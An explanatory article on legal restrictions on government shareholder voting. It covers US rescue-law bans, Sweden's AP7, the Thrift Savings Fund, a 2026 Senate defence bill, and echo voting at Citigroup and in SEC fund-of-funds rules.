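# Legal limits on how governments vote the shares they own

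## How a government's shares become votes, and who casts them

A government that buys shares in a company ordinarily gets a claim on the profits and a vote, like any other buyer. But quite a few governments have held shares that they could not vote, or could vote only in a prescribed way. A law barred some from voting at all. Others had agreed by contract to follow the recommendations of the company's board, or had bought into a company whose charter capped the votes of any single shareholder. These are all "voting restrictions", meaning rules that limit whether, how or how far a shareholder may vote its shares.

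The subject has become topical in the United States, where the federal government has bought into dozens of companies since January 2025. *Trump's Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that by late October 2026 an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had counted 40 announced or completed stakes, and the Council on Foreign Relations had counted 43. No agency publishes an official list, and some of the deals are still unsigned. In July, *Washington's Growing Portfolio* (Hillman, 2026) valued the 39 deals announced by then at $27.7 billion. The largest share purchase was in the chipmaker Intel, where the government has agreed to vote with the board on most matters. There are also proposals for stakes in AI developers.

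### Why anyone would limit a public owner's vote

The usual worry is that ministers will manage companies for political ends. *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says that a government with a stake may push a company into decisions that serve public policy at the expense of its long-term finances. The government may also own part of one firm while regulating that firm's whole industry, and it may favour companies with political friends. These risks threaten private investors' money, so a company that wants their capital has reason to ask the state to promise restraint. CSIS thinks the terms of the Intel deal have eased some critics' fears for now. Competition law can give a state another reason to limit its voting rights. Merger authorities commonly ask whether a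 stake gives its holder influence over a company, and a state that owns parts of several rivals can more easily show that it lacks influence if it cannot vote the shares.

The objection to the state not voting its shares is that the vote is part of what the public paid for. If the state doesn't vote, the remaining shareholders choose the directors, and their interests may differ from the public's. Non-voting shares would also be of little use to the American progressives who now want to use government stakes to pursue policy goals. Schatz (2026), in *The Trump administration is taking stakes in more companies*, describes former Biden officials who urge Democrats to explore equity stakes, with more guardrails, as a tool of climate and labour policy. Mueller (2026), in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*, reports that progressives are already thinking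 about how to handle the existing holdings after 2028.

A third camp opposes government share ownership even with limits on the government's role. *Senate NDAA Would Give the Pentagon an Equity Portfolio* (DeHaven, 2026) argues that such limits are better than none but beside the point, because they make public ownership look responsible and so help it last. This is an argument against buying shares, and it leaves open what should happen to the votes on shares the government already holds.

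### What shareholders decide

Delaware law is the natural example because more than 68% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, are incorporated in Delaware, according to the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board of directors manages the company or oversees those who do. Shareholders have no right to run daily operations, and every American state has an equivalent rule, according to Open Casebook, an online law textbook. A shareholder, whether a government or a private investor, ordinarily has no vote on which factory to build, which customer to turn away or whom to appoint as chief executive.

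Shareholders vote on only a few matters. They elect the directors, normally once a year. Holders of a majority of the shares can also remove directors with or without cause, although they generally need cause if the directors serve staggered terms. Mergers ordinarily need shareholder approval, as do most changes to the charter (the company's founding document, which Delaware calls the certificate of incorporation). The charter sets how many shares the company may issue. The board can issue shares up to that limit, but raising it requires a charter amendment and therefore generally a shareholder vote.

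Shareholders can vote on mergers and charter changes only after the board proposes them. According to Open Casebook, a charter amendment needs the approval of both the board and a majority of shareholders. A government with a large minority stake can therefore help block a merger but cannot start one. Elections of directors are different, and they matter most here because whoever can replace the board indirectly controls every decision on which shareholders have no vote. A restriction that removed the state's vote on mergers but not its vote on directors would leave the state with the greater power.

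A majority holder can act without a meeting. Unless the charter forbids it, shareholders with enough votes to pass a measure can pass it by signing a written consent, without prior notice to the others. A restriction that applies only to votes "at a meeting" would not cover written consents.

### Shares without votes, and two ways of counting

Each share carries one vote unless the company's charter provides otherwise, which it often does. Under the Delaware Code, a company may issue classes of stock with full, limited or no voting powers. Holders of non-voting stock have an economic claim on the company but generally cannot vote. They can still vote on a charter amendment that would harm the rights of their class, even if the charter otherwise denies them a vote. A Delaware charter therefore cannot create a perfect vote ban, a rule under which the government may own shares but may not vote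 them at all.

Official descriptions of a stake don't always make clear whether it carries votes. When the US Commerce Department signed letters of intent with four companies in October 2026, it described its future stakes as "minority, non-controlling, non-voting", as Ehsan reports. A July 2026 release from the department's standards institute, NIST (2026), described an earlier batch only as "minority, non-controlling". That leaves the voting rights unclear, because a 5% shareholder can vote without controlling the company. Warrants, which are rights to buy shares later, carry no vote until the holder uses them. The Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* includes companies in which the government holds only warrants, so the government can vote in only some of the companies in its portfolio.

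The effect of not voting depends on how the company counts a majority. Some decisions need a majority of the votes cast, while others need a majority of the votes outstanding, meaning all the votes that exist. Under the Delaware Code, mergers and most charter changes need a majority of the votes outstanding.

Suppose a company has 1,000 shares, the government holds 100 of them, and the holders of 600 of the other 900 vote. The table shows how many of those 600 shares must be voted in favour for a proposal to pass.

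| The government's 100 shares | Majority of votes outstanding | Majority of votes cast |
|---|---|---|
| vote in favour | 401 | 251 |
| could vote, but stay silent under a promise | 501 | 301 |
| are non-voting stock | 451 | 301 |

In the middle row, a government's promise not to vote has the same effect as a vote against the merger. Supporters need 83.5% of the other votes cast, compared with 66.8% if the government votes with them. Non-voting stock hinders supporters less, because the law counts only shares that are entitled to vote, so the government's 100 shares are excluded from the total. A government that wants to be neutral therefore has to consider how it gives up its vote. If it holds at least half of the shares entitled to vote, its absence can even prevent the meeting from doing business, since the default quorum is a majority of those shares.

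Companies are not always sure which of the two counts applies. In a case before the Delaware Courts, a company had told its shareholders that an increase in its authorised shares would pass if more votes were cast for it than against. The plaintiff argued that this was the wrong test, citing a charter clause about a majority of all outstanding voting power. Since 1 August 2026, the Delaware Code has applied the votes-cast test to a common form of such clause at listed companies, unless the charter expressly opts out. By default, ordinary resolutions need a majority of the shares present, so a holder who attends and abstains counts against the proposal, while a holder who does not attend is not counted.

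### From the head of government to the ballot

Officials, not the head of government, vote a government's shares. In Delaware the stock ledger, the company's register of shareholders, is the only evidence of who may vote, and it will normally list a ministry or agency. For the July awards, NIST names the Commerce Department as the recipient of the stakes, so a president who wants those shares voted a certain way has to instruct the secretary of commerce. A department official then signs a proxy, a document that authorises someone to cast the department's votes at the meeting. At a listed company, inspectors appointed by the company check the proxies and count the votes.

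A rule can intervene at each of these steps, though with very different effect.

Company law does not govern the instructions an official receives on how to vote the government's shares. Under the Delaware Code, the inspectors who count the votes may examine little more than the proxies, the ballots and the company's regular books and records, so the count is the same whether the official who signed was following a president's order, a committee's advice or her own judgement. Only public law can restrict such instructions, for example through a statute that gives the decision to an independent body and forbids ministers to direct it. Without such a restriction, the head of government can usually replace a minister who refuses to vote as instructed.

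A government can transfer its shares to trustees under a written voting trust, for whatever period the agreement fixes. The trustees are then listed in the share register and vote instead of the ministry. They must be on the register by the record date, which the board may set up to 60 days before the meeting, because the right to vote belongs to whoever is registered on that date.

A government can also leave the shares where they are and give a standing proxy to someone outside the government, but this is a weaker device. Shareholders can ordinarily revoke a proxy until the polls close. Delaware law treats a proxy as irrevocable only if its text says so and the holder has a sufficient legal interest in the shares or the company. An independent expert has no such interest, so the government can revoke the proxy if it dislikes how the expert votes.

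The inspectors have to establish the voting power of every share, so if the charter gives the government's shares no votes, or caps their votes, the inspectors apply that limit when they count and nobody needs to sue. A ballot that breaks only a promise looks valid on its face, and the inspectors may well count it. The company or a shareholder must then ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's court for company disputes, to rule on the result of the vote.

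### Where a restriction gets its force

Any of these devices can be created by a policy, a contract, a charter or a statute, and the same words can have quite different force in each. The differences lie in who can change the restriction, who can enforce it, and what it leaves the government free to do. From here on, a restriction is "binding" if the government cannot drop it on its own and someone else can enforce it. It is "discretionary" if the government adopted it as policy and can drop it at will.

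If a ministry announces a policy of passive ownership, it or a later ministry can reverse that policy, and as a rule nobody can take it to court over the change. A restriction can remain at the policy level for some time. The October letters of intent describe the stakes as "non-voting", but a letter of intent comes before the final agreement, and the restriction will bind nobody until it is written into a contract or the terms of the stock.

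A contract cannot be changed without the other side's consent. The Delaware Code lets a company contract with its current or prospective shareholders, and lets shareholders agree among themselves in writing how they will vote. Enforcement is the weak point, because the natural claimant is the company, and its directors would have to sue a shareholder that may also be the company's regulator, customer and source of subsidy. Other shareholders who never signed will often have no claim of their own. A contract also restricts only what its text covers, so when it applies to "most matters", the exceptions are worth reading first.

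A charter restriction is harder to remove. To give votes back to non-voting shares, the board must propose an amendment and a majority of the voting stock must approve it. The government cannot vote the non-voting shares on that amendment. Any shareholder can ask the court to rule on a disputed result. The protection weakens as the government's other holdings grow, because a government with a majority of the voting stock can elect a board that will propose the change. A charter also does not stop the government from buying more voting shares.

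A statute can constrain the government more than other limits can, because it can bind ministers and officials as well as the shares. Only the legislature can change it, which is a real obstacle for a head of government who lacks a majority there but a small one for a head of government who has one. It is often unclear who can enforce a statute, because it may forbid a ministry to vote without giving anyone the right to sue. A statute's scope can also be unclear. The defence bill that a US Senate committee reported in 2026 would let a Pentagon office buy up to half of a company while barring it, in DeHaven's summary, from "board seats, directors, or other voting representation". That wording clearly keeps the office's nominees off the board, but it is much less clear whether it would also stop the office from voting its shares at shareholder meetings.

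## Laws that forbid a government to vote its shares

Congress has barred the government from voting its shares before, in plainer words than the Senate committee used in 2026. The CARES Act, the coronavirus relief law of March 2020, let the Treasury lend to troubled companies and take shares or warrants in return. Under section 4003(d), which PolicyRisk's *Emergency relief and taxpayer protections* reproduces, the Treasury secretary "shall not exercise voting power" on common stock "acquired under this section". The ban has no exceptions and gives the secretary no discretion.

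Under a ban like this, the government keeps its shares and nobody votes them. Other bans transfer the votes to someone else. The retirement fund for US federal employees, for example, owns shares in most large American companies, but the law forbids officials to vote them, so private asset managers do. Leaving shares unvoted usually gives the other shareholders' votes more weight, although, as the merger example showed, it can also have the same effect as voting against. Transferring the votes instead adds a new voter with its own views.

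### The rescue laws of 2008 and 2020

The CARES ban covers only common stock that the Treasury acquired through certain loans and loan guarantees, whether it received the shares immediately or by exercising a warrant. Congress originally set aside up to $46 billion for this aid to airlines, related businesses such as aircraft repair firms, and companies critical to national security. Before aiding a listed company, the secretary had to obtain a warrant or an equity interest in it. An unlisted company could instead offer senior debt, which ranks ahead of other claims.

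The ban doesn't apply to preferred stock, even if that stock carries votes, or to shares in the same company that the government acquires under a different law. If the Treasury held 5% of an airline under the CARES Act and later bought another 5% under a new programme, it could vote only the new shares. The ban also names only the secretary, so if the Treasury transferred its shares to another department, that department could argue that it may vote them. Congress cut the CARES Act programme's funding to zero from January 2021, but the ban remains in the code and applies to any shares the Treasury kept.

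Section 113(d) of the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act, the bank rescue law of October 2008, restricts voting indirectly, through a condition on spending. The Treasury may buy a troubled asset from a listed financial institution only if the institution also gives it a warrant. The Treasury secretary chooses whether the warrant is for "nonvoting common stock or preferred stock" or for voting stock on which the secretary "agrees not to exercise voting power".

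While the government holds the shares, non-voting common stock and a promise not to vote limit it in much the same way. After a sale, a private buyer still can't vote the non-voting stock but can vote the stock covered by the promise, because only the secretary made that promise. A buyer should therefore be willing to pay more for the voting stock, which makes the promise better for taxpayers. Non-voting stock is the better choice for anyone who doubts that the government will keep its word.

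Congress seems to have foreseen that some banks would not have enough non-voting shares to issue. Each institution had to guarantee that its charter authorised enough of them. If the charter did not, and shareholders would not vote to authorise more, the secretary could accept a senior debt note of equivalent value.

The 2008 ban covers only stock that the Treasury obtains through the warrants the act requires. For unlisted institutions, the act requires only a warrant for common or preferred stock, or for senior debt, and doesn't limit voting. It also requires the secretary to exempt small transactions, up to a cumulative maximum of $100 million per institution. Voting rights on stock that the Treasury bought directly depended on the terms of each security. Massad (2009), a legal analysis of the bank investments, examines these rights alongside dividends, redemption and transfer restrictions.

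Section 113(d) therefore did not cover common stock that the Treasury acquired in other ways. The Treasury received Citigroup common stock in exchange for preferred shares, and General Motors common stock through the carmaker's bankruptcy. Any limits on voting those shares had to come from contracts or from the Treasury's own policy.

There is little evidence of compliance with the 2008 ban, mainly because the ban rarely applied. The Treasury generally sold its bank warrants, either back to the banks or at auction, instead of using them to buy shares. Neither rescue law's voting clause requires the secretary to report on unvoted shares. The 2008 experience is therefore a poor guide to whether a Treasury secretary would obey such a ban in a contest that the administration badly wanted to win.

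### Sweden's AP7, silent only at home

Sweden forbids AP7, one of its state pension funds, to vote its shares in Swedish companies but lets it vote abroad. AP7 is a government agency that runs the default fund in the premium pension, the part of Sweden's public pension that savers can invest as they choose. It manages more than SEK 1,500 billion (about €130 billion) for more than six million people. According to its voting policy, AP7 aims to vote at every general meeting where it has votes, except those of Swedish companies, where the AP Funds Act, the law that governs the state pension funds, does not permit it to vote (AP7, 2026).

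The ban may have exceptions. AP7's ownership guidelines, *Riktlinjer för ägarstyrning* (2023), described the law as forbidding it to vote Swedish shares "i normalfallet" (normally). Any exceptions are presumably narrow, since the 2026 policy mentions none.

The ban has survived two rounds of amendment. The *Lag om ändring i lagen (2000:192) om allmänna pensionsfonder* (2022), published in Svensk författningssamling, Sweden's official statute series, rewrote much of the chapter on AP7 without lifting the ban. Parliament then reorganised the pension funds into four separate agencies, including AP7. The reform act in Svensk författningssamling (2025) changes only sections 2 b and 6 of the chapter on AP7, and AP7 still treated the ban as law in March 2026. A government report once proposed lifting AP7's voting restrictions, according to Responsible Investor's *Sweden weighs up ESG law for euro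 80bn AP funds*.

The ban may have lasted partly because it is tied to a pension agreement among five parties. The AP Funds Act goes back to a government bill, Regeringen's *AP-fonden i det reformerade pensionssystemet* (2000), which carried out part of that agreement. A government that changed the act on its own would risk reopening the agreement.

The ban is in tension with the act's requirement, in force since 2023, that AP7 manage its savers' money through responsible ownership. AP7 calls voting its "most comprehensive and systematic means of influencing companies", but it cannot vote at Swedish companies. It can still talk to their managers or exclude a company from its portfolio. The most likely reason the ban covers only Swedish companies is that the Swedish state already regulates and taxes them, whereas AP7's votes at foreign companies give the government very little extra power.

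The act also limits AP7's share of the votes in a company, so AP7 will rarely leave more than 10% of a listed Swedish company's votes unused. It generally may not buy shares that would take it past 10% of the votes in any company, Swedish or foreign. The ceiling is 35% for unlisted private equity companies, and some property companies are exempt. If AP7 goes over the limit, it must sell the excess as soon as market conditions make that sensible.

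Outsiders can check AP7's behaviour more easily than the US Treasury's, because AP7 publishes its vote on every agenda item and a vote at a Swedish company ought to show up. IPE, a trade publication on pensions, reports that AP7 votes at about 99% of the meetings where it has voting rights, that last year's meetings were in 50 countries, and that it does not vote at Swedish companies. These are AP7's own figures. Since AP7 votes almost everywhere else, it is clearly not missing Swedish meetings through neglect, which makes it better evidence than the American rescue laws that a state investor can operate under a vote ban for years.

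### Gilson and Milhaupt's proposal for foreign governments

AP7 is free to vote at American companies, but a 2008 proposal would probably have ended that. *Sovereign Wealth Funds and Corporate Governance*, a Stanford Law Review article by the American law professors Ronald Gilson and Curtis Milhaupt, proposed that shares in an American company should lose their votes when an entity controlled by a foreign government acquires them, and regain those votes when the entity sells to a private owner. Several sovereign wealth funds, which are investment funds owned by governments, had just bought large stakes in American banks. These funds were from Asia and the Persian Gulf, and critics feared that the governments behind them would use the shares for political or industrial ends.

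Because the vote is restored when the government sells the share, the rule doesn't hurt a fund that cares only about returns. If a share is worth $100 with its vote and $95 without, such a fund buys at $100, collects its dividends and can sell at the full market price, because the next owner will be able to vote. A government that hoped to steer the company pays the same $100 but gets no vote. Officials don't have to guess which kind of investor they are dealing with, since the rule is the same for both and only the government with strategic aims has a reason to object.

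The 2008 bank rescue used the same approach a few months later, allowing the Treasury to take voting stock and promise not to vote it. In both cases, the voting right is suspended while a state owns the share.

One objection to the proposal is that suspending a large shareholder's votes does not remove its other influence. Managers will still listen to it because they may want more of its capital or fear that it will dump its shares. A defender of the proposal can reply that informal pressure is weaker when the shareholder cannot help remove directors who ignore it, and that the United States has other tools for the dangerous cases, such as national security reviews of foreign investments. That reply seems fair for a foreign fund with a small stake, but it is much less convincing for a home government, which has many other ways to put pressure on the company.

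These laws can also hurt the company's other shareholders. Some state funds are patient, careful investors whose votes might help to discipline bad managers. Taking those votes away makes incumbent managers more secure and gives any large private shareholder more power. Defenders of these laws have to argue that the benefits outweigh this loss. The loss is probably small where the funds had no intention of voting against management, but in that case the law also prevents very little.

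Foreign governments might also treat the rule as discrimination and retaliate against American public pension funds that vote abroad. The proposal is milder than a ban on investment, since foreign governments could still buy shares at the market price, but a government that regards its fund as an ordinary investor may not be reassured.

Evasion is a harder objection to answer. A government could hold its interest through a friendly private company, and the rule would then depend on how well officials could trace control. It could also sell a block of shares just before the record date for an important vote to a buyer who shared its aims, and that buyer could then vote them. To prevent this, the law would have to test whether the buyer was independent, which would bring back some of the guesswork about motives that the proposal was supposed to avoid.

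Congress never enacted the proposal. Its most useful idea for a government that owns shares in domestic companies is that a vote ban can end when the government sells the shares. That would protect the public's investment better than permanently non-voting stock.

### The Thrift Savings Fund, where private managers vote

The Thrift Savings Fund holds the retirement savings of US federal employees and members of the armed forces, in about 7.3 million accounts. Congress created it in 1986 and has barred officials from voting its shares ever since. The current rule, 5 U.S.C. 8438(f), covers the board that runs the fund, its executive director, "other Government agencies", and current and former federal employees and members of Congress. They "may not exercise voting rights" on securities the fund owns.

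This list closes gaps in the rescue laws. The ban covers every agency for as long as the fund owns the shares, so moving them to a different agency would not let that agency vote them. The ban applies to every security in the fund, however the fund acquired it. Congress also required the main stock fund to copy a widely recognised index of American shares, so the board cannot buy into a company to influence it.

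The statute does not name anyone to vote in the government's place. In practice, the fund's private managers, BlackRock and State Street, vote the shares under their own policies. This adds to the voting power of two firms that already vote for millions of other investors. BlackRock's representatives told the board in July 2026 that the firm manages about nine trillion dollars of index investments worldwide.

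In November 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to bar the managers from voting the fund's shares, according to Ballotpedia's *Senator proposes limits on proxy voting in federal retirement plan* (2025). He wanted to stop them from using the shares to support environmental proposals, among others. Barring the managers while keeping the 1986 ban would leave nobody to vote the shares. Giving the votes to the Federal Retirement Thrift Investment Board (FRTIB), the agency that runs the fund, would mean repealing part of the ban, and would put a government body in charge of votes across the American stock market. By late July 2026 the House had passed several large bills, including its annual defence bill, but none had provisions directly about the fund, according to FRTIB's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Board Members* (2026).

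The fund has the most regular checks of any of these arrangements. Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, audits the two managers' votes every quarter. It found no departures from the managers' policies in the third or fourth quarter of 2025 or the first quarter of 2026, according to the FRTIB reports on the 2025 quarters and the July 2026 minutes. An earlier audit, also discussed at an FRTIB board meeting, found one exception at State Street and none at BlackRock.

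These audits compare each vote with the manager's own policy, which is slightly different from testing compliance with the ban. If an official persuaded BlackRock to cast an unusual vote, it might well show up as an exception, but votes cast under a policy that an official had persuaded BlackRock to change would not. The statute forbids officials to "exercise" voting rights, which arguably covers ordering a manager how to vote, but the clause does not mention requests or hints. The board also hires the managers, and could in principle prefer a firm whose policies it liked.

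### The Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027

Section 1051 of the Senate's defence bill would let the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital, which finances companies important to defence, buy equity for work on critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries (*Senate Bill 4784*, 2026, as reproduced by the website Bill Sponsor). The section would not cover a stake in a company merely because the company develops AI. The office could invest at most $500 million in any one company, and the Defense Department as a whole could hold at most 50% of it. The authority would expire at the end of 2037.

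The bill bans "any other form of voting representation", and it is unclear whether this would also stop the office from voting at shareholder meetings. The phrase follows "board seats" and "directors", and courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the listed items. Here, that could mean a nominee with a vote on a board committee. Congress also could have copied the CARES Act's wording but did not.

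The broader reading, however, better fits the purpose of the clause. A director of the office who could vote half of a company's shares could have a decisive say in choosing its board, so a ban on holding board seats would achieve very little. Adding a sentence from the CARES Act would settle the matter.

The table compares the wording of the five rules.

| Rule | Who may not vote | Shares covered | What happens to the votes |
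|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 bank rescue, section 113(d) | Treasury secretary | stock from warrants in listed financial institutions | unused, or the stock has none |
| CARES Act, section 4003(d) | Treasury secretary | common stock acquired under section 4003 | unused |
| Thrift Savings Fund, 5 U.S.C. 8438(f) | the board, all other agencies, federal employees, members of Congress | everything the fund owns | private managers cast them |
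| Sweden's AP Funds Act | AP7 | normally all shares in Swedish companies | unused |
| S. 4784, section 1051 | director of the Office of Strategic Capital, on the broader reading | equity bought under section 1051 | unused, on the broader reading |

The bill relies on Congress's control of information and money to enforce its limits. Before each investment, the director would have to certify to the congressional defence committees that the company could not get enough credit on reasonable terms or could not expand in time without the investment. The director would also have to certify that the investment was the most practical option and served national security. Section 1052 would require the office to review the company's ownership, including any foreign influence and any conflicts of interest between its leaders and federal officials.

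Section 1053 is more useful on voting, because it would let members of Congress see the voting terms while there was still time to object. Within five days of signing a term sheet, the office would have to brief the committees and send them a notice that included the unredacted term sheet. It could then sign a binding agreement only after 15 business days, or 30 if the investment was $50 million or more. The secretary of defense would also have to hand over the term sheets of the department's past equity investments within 30 days of the bill becoming law.

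A separate clause in section 1055 would apply to existing stakes. It would freeze funding for the Economic Defense Unit, a Pentagon office that reviews or approves investment projects, until the secretary certified that the department had no board seat and no "other form of voting representation or control" in any company whose equity it held. An option to acquire either would also prevent certification. If voting representation includes the votes on ordinary shares, the secretary could not truthfully certify this while the department owned any voting stock. The department would have to exchange that stock for non-voting stock or leave the unit's funding frozen.

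A funding freeze has an advantage over a ban alone because it takes effect without a lawsuit. But the secretary would have to make this certification only once, and the section would not restore the freeze if the department acquired votes a year later.

The bill is also meant to stop the Pentagon from avoiding the limits by using other powers. Section 1054 would make the Office of Strategic Capital's authority the only authority for equity investments under title 10, the part of the US Code that covers the armed forces. The clause would not cover the Defense Production Act, which is in title 50 and which the government can also use to support industry. It also would not cover investments by the Commerce Department, which holds many of the newer federal stakes.

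None of these provisions was law in early December 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee reported the bill on 15 June, and the House passed its own defence bill in the summer. The two chambers must agree on a single text, and the House does not have to accept the Senate's limits on votes and ownership. In December The Washington Sun reported that lawmakers were still considering tighter export controls on AI chips for the annual defence bill, so its contents were not settled.

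## Voting in proportion to the other shareholders

A vote ban leaves the government's shares unvoted or passes their votes to someone else. Under echo voting, also called mirror voting, the government votes its shares but must split them for and against in the same proportion as the other shareholders. If a president ordered a minister to vote for a merger, the order could not lawfully change the count, because the other shareholders' votes alone determine the split.

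### How the count works

The inspectors first count the other shareholders' votes. The state then splits its block in the same ratio, the inspectors add it to the totals, and the company declares the result. Nobody knows the final ratio until the others have finished voting, so the state will usually need to sign a proxy in advance that requires its holder to follow the ratio.

Suppose a company has 100 shares and the state holds 20 of them. The other shareholders cast 42 votes for a merger and 18 against, and the owners of the remaining 20 shares don't vote. Since 70% of the other shareholders' votes were in favour, a state that votes in proportion to them casts 14 of its votes for the merger and 6 against.

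| The state's 20 shares | Votes for | Votes against | In favour, as a share of votes cast | In favour, as a share of all 100 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay unvoted | 42 | 18 | 70% | 42% |
| echo the others | 56 | 24 | 70% | 56% |
| vote in favour | 62 | 18 | 77.5% | 62% |
| vote against | 42 | 38 | 52.5% | 42% |

If the company counts only votes cast, echoing the other shareholders has the same result as not voting, because adding votes in an existing ratio cannot change the ratio. But a Delaware merger needs a majority of the votes outstanding. The merger gets 42 votes and fails if the state does not vote, and gets 56 and passes if the state echoes. A government that wants to stay out of a merger vote without blocking the merger should therefore echo.

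Even so, echoing slightly favours approval. If the other shareholders cast 60 votes, supporters need 38 of them when the state echoes, compared with 41 when the state holds non-voting stock. This is because the state votes all of its shares, while a quarter of the other shares go unvoted. A state could remove this advantage by leaving a quarter of its own shares unvoted too.

Echoed shares also count towards the quorum. This helps a company whose shareholders rarely vote, but it can let a very small group decide. If the state holds 40 of 100 shares and the owners of 15 others turn up, the 55 shares present meet Delaware's default quorum. Eight of those 15 votes can then carry an ordinary resolution.

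### How a founder can gain control

Echoing favours neither side of a vote, but it does favour large shareholders over small ones. Suppose the state holds 40 of a company's 100 shares, the founder holds 31, and small investors hold the other 29. If everyone votes, the state splits its votes in the same ratio as the other 60, of which the founder casts 31, or 51.7%. The founder therefore wins every simple-majority vote with less than a third of the shares, even if all the small investors are opposed.

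Let h be a shareholder's fraction of all the votes and s the state's fraction. The shareholder casts h and the state adds s × h/(1 − s) on the same side, for a total of h/(1 − s). The shareholder has control when this total exceeds one half, which happens when h exceeds (1 − s)/2. A founder therefore needs more than 45% of the votes if the state holds 10%, and more than 30% if the state holds 40%. These figures assume that everyone votes, and the founder's share of the vote rises if some other shareholders don't. For example, if the state holds 40 of 100 shares, the founder 31 and small investors 29, and 10 of the small investors' shares aren't voted, the founder has 31 of the 50 votes cast by shareholders other than the state, or 62%.

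The founder would also gain part of this power if the state left its 40 shares unvoted. The founder would then have 51.7% of the votes cast, enough to choose the directors. But a merger needs 51 of the 100 votes, so the founder would have to win over 20 of the small investors' 29. With echoing, the founder needs none of them, because the state's block adds 20.7 votes to the founder's 31.

One remedy is to make the state copy only the votes of shareholders who are independent of the founder. In this example, the founder would then need at least 8 of the small investors' 29 votes to win. However, each small investor's vote would count as almost two and a half votes, so an activist fund with a few per cent of the shares could become very powerful.

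The government can also get around an echo rule through shares held by another public body. If a ministry with 40% of the shares must echo the other shareholders, but a state pension fund with 10% may vote as it likes, the fund casts 10 of the 60 votes that set the ratio and so controls 16.7% of the total vote. The rule therefore needs to cover every public body that owns shares in the company. Even then, ministers can lobby private shareholders, whose votes carry the same extra weight.

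### The Treasury at Citigroup

The US Treasury agreed by contract to vote its shares in proportion to the other shareholders' votes when it became the largest owner of Citigroup, a bank it had rescued in the financial crisis. In July 2009 it exchanged $25 billion of preferred stock for about 7.7 billion common shares, according to U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Public Offering of Citigroup Common Stock* (2010). That was about a third of the bank's common stock. The 2008 voting ban did not cover these shares.

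Citigroup's *Exchange Agreement*, dated 9 June 2009, obliged the Treasury to vote "in the same proportion (for, against or abstain) as all other shares". Copying abstentions matters because an abstention counts against an ordinary resolution. The duty also covered written consents, and the Treasury had to attend every shareholder meeting so that there would be a quorum.

The exceptions, which the agreement called "Designated Matters", were much more important than the rule. The Treasury could vote as it pleased on:

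- the election and removal of directors
- mergers
- a sale of substantially all the company's assets
- a dissolution of the company
- share issues that needed a shareholder vote
- changes to the charter or bylaws.

The Treasury's 2009 shareholder principles, which it also applied at General Motors, took a similar approach. The matters on which it voted in proportion to the other shareholders were mostly advisory votes on pay, the choice of auditor and shareholders' own proposals. It could vote as it chose on directors, so a Treasury secretary who wanted to replace Citigroup's board could have used the government's votes to try.

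Other securities in the same deal had stricter terms. The Treasury gave up the right to vote any shares it might acquire through its warrant. On 2009 proposals to change the terms of Citigroup's preferred stock, it had to vote in proportion to the other preferred shareholders, with no exceptions.

The agreement also had an unusually practical remedy. The Treasury gave Citigroup's chief executive, chairman and general counsel a proxy over its common shares, which they could use only if the Treasury failed to vote in proportion to the other shareholders when required. The agreement called the proxy irrevocable and "coupled with an interest", as Delaware law requires. If the proxy was enforceable, Citigroup could correct a breach at the meeting without suing the government that had rescued it. The weakness was that the Treasury and Citigroup could amend the agreement without anyone else's consent,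 including that of the other shareholders, whose votes the rule was supposed to respect.

The Treasury held the shares during only one annual meeting, in April 2010. The agenda in Citigroup's *Preliminary Proxy Statement* (2010) included both kinds of matter. According to elEconomista's *Treasury votes for Citigroup reverse share split*, the Treasury backed all 15 nominees for the board. It also supported a reverse stock split, which merges existing shares into fewer, and issuing shares to settle $1.7 billion of employee awards. It voted proportionally in the advisory vote on executive pay.

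The Treasury voted in proportion to the other shareholders when the agreement required it, but this was a weak test of its restraint. The pay vote could not bind the company, and the Treasury had more control over pay through the exchange agreement, which capped the 2009 bonuses of Citigroup's senior leaders at 60% of an earlier year's total unless the Treasury approved more. By December 2010 the Treasury had disposed of about 5.3 billion of its shares and was offering the last 2.4 billion for sale.

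### American funds that own other funds

Financial regulators have used echo voting more routinely, to stop one investment fund from controlling another. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, reports in its rule-making document *Fund of Funds Arrangements* (2020) that American mutual funds investing mainly in other funds had $2.54 trillion in assets in 2019, up from $469 billion in 2008. Congress had capped how much of one fund another may own. The SEC's Rule 12d1-4, adopted in October 2020, lets funds exceed those caps if they meet conditions that include limits on voting.

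A fund's duty to echo the other shareholders' votes depends on the size of its stake. Mayer Brown's *SEC Adopts Fund of Funds Arrangements Rule* (2020) explains that a fund must echo once it holds more than 10% of the votes in a closed-end fund, which has a fixed number of shares that investors trade among themselves. For an open-end fund, which issues and redeems its own shares on demand, the threshold is 25%, and the duty arises only if the stake passes 25% because other investors have withdrawn. The law firm Schulte Roth & Zabel attributes the lower threshold to the annual meetings that closed-end funds must hold, which make them easier targets for shareholders who want to replace the board. The SEC first proposed a threshold of 3%, according to JD Supra, a website that publishes law firms' articles. In the final rule, it evidently accepted that much larger holders could vote freely without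 controlling a fund.

Two details of the SEC rule would be useful in a rule for governments. The SEC's guide, *Fund of Funds*, explains that a fund must add its holdings to those of its advisory group, meaning the other funds and firms connected with its manager. A similar requirement for governments would close the gap left by a state pension fund that votes freely. The rule also covers a fund whose only shareholders are other funds, so that there are no independent votes to copy. An acquiring fund may then ask its own investors how to vote, a method called pass-through voting. A government that owned a whole company, or shared it only with other public bodies, would also have no independent votes to copy, but polling every citizen before each shareholder meeting would be impractical.

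A fund must echo the other shareholders' votes to qualify for the exemption, so a fund that refuses loses its legal basis for holding such a large stake. A legislature could also make a ministry's authority to own shares conditional on echoing. It would then have to decide who would force the ministry to sell if it refused, a role that a regulator independent of the fund fills in a fund's case.

### South Korea's shadow voting

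South Korea used proportional voting for shareholders who did not turn up. The Korea Securities Depository, the country's central register for listed shares, could vote the shares of owners who had given no instructions. If a company asked, the depository voted these shares in the same proportions as the shares whose owners had given instructions, as Institutional Shareholder Services' *2015 Proxy Season Review* (2015) describes. Koreans called this "shadow voting".

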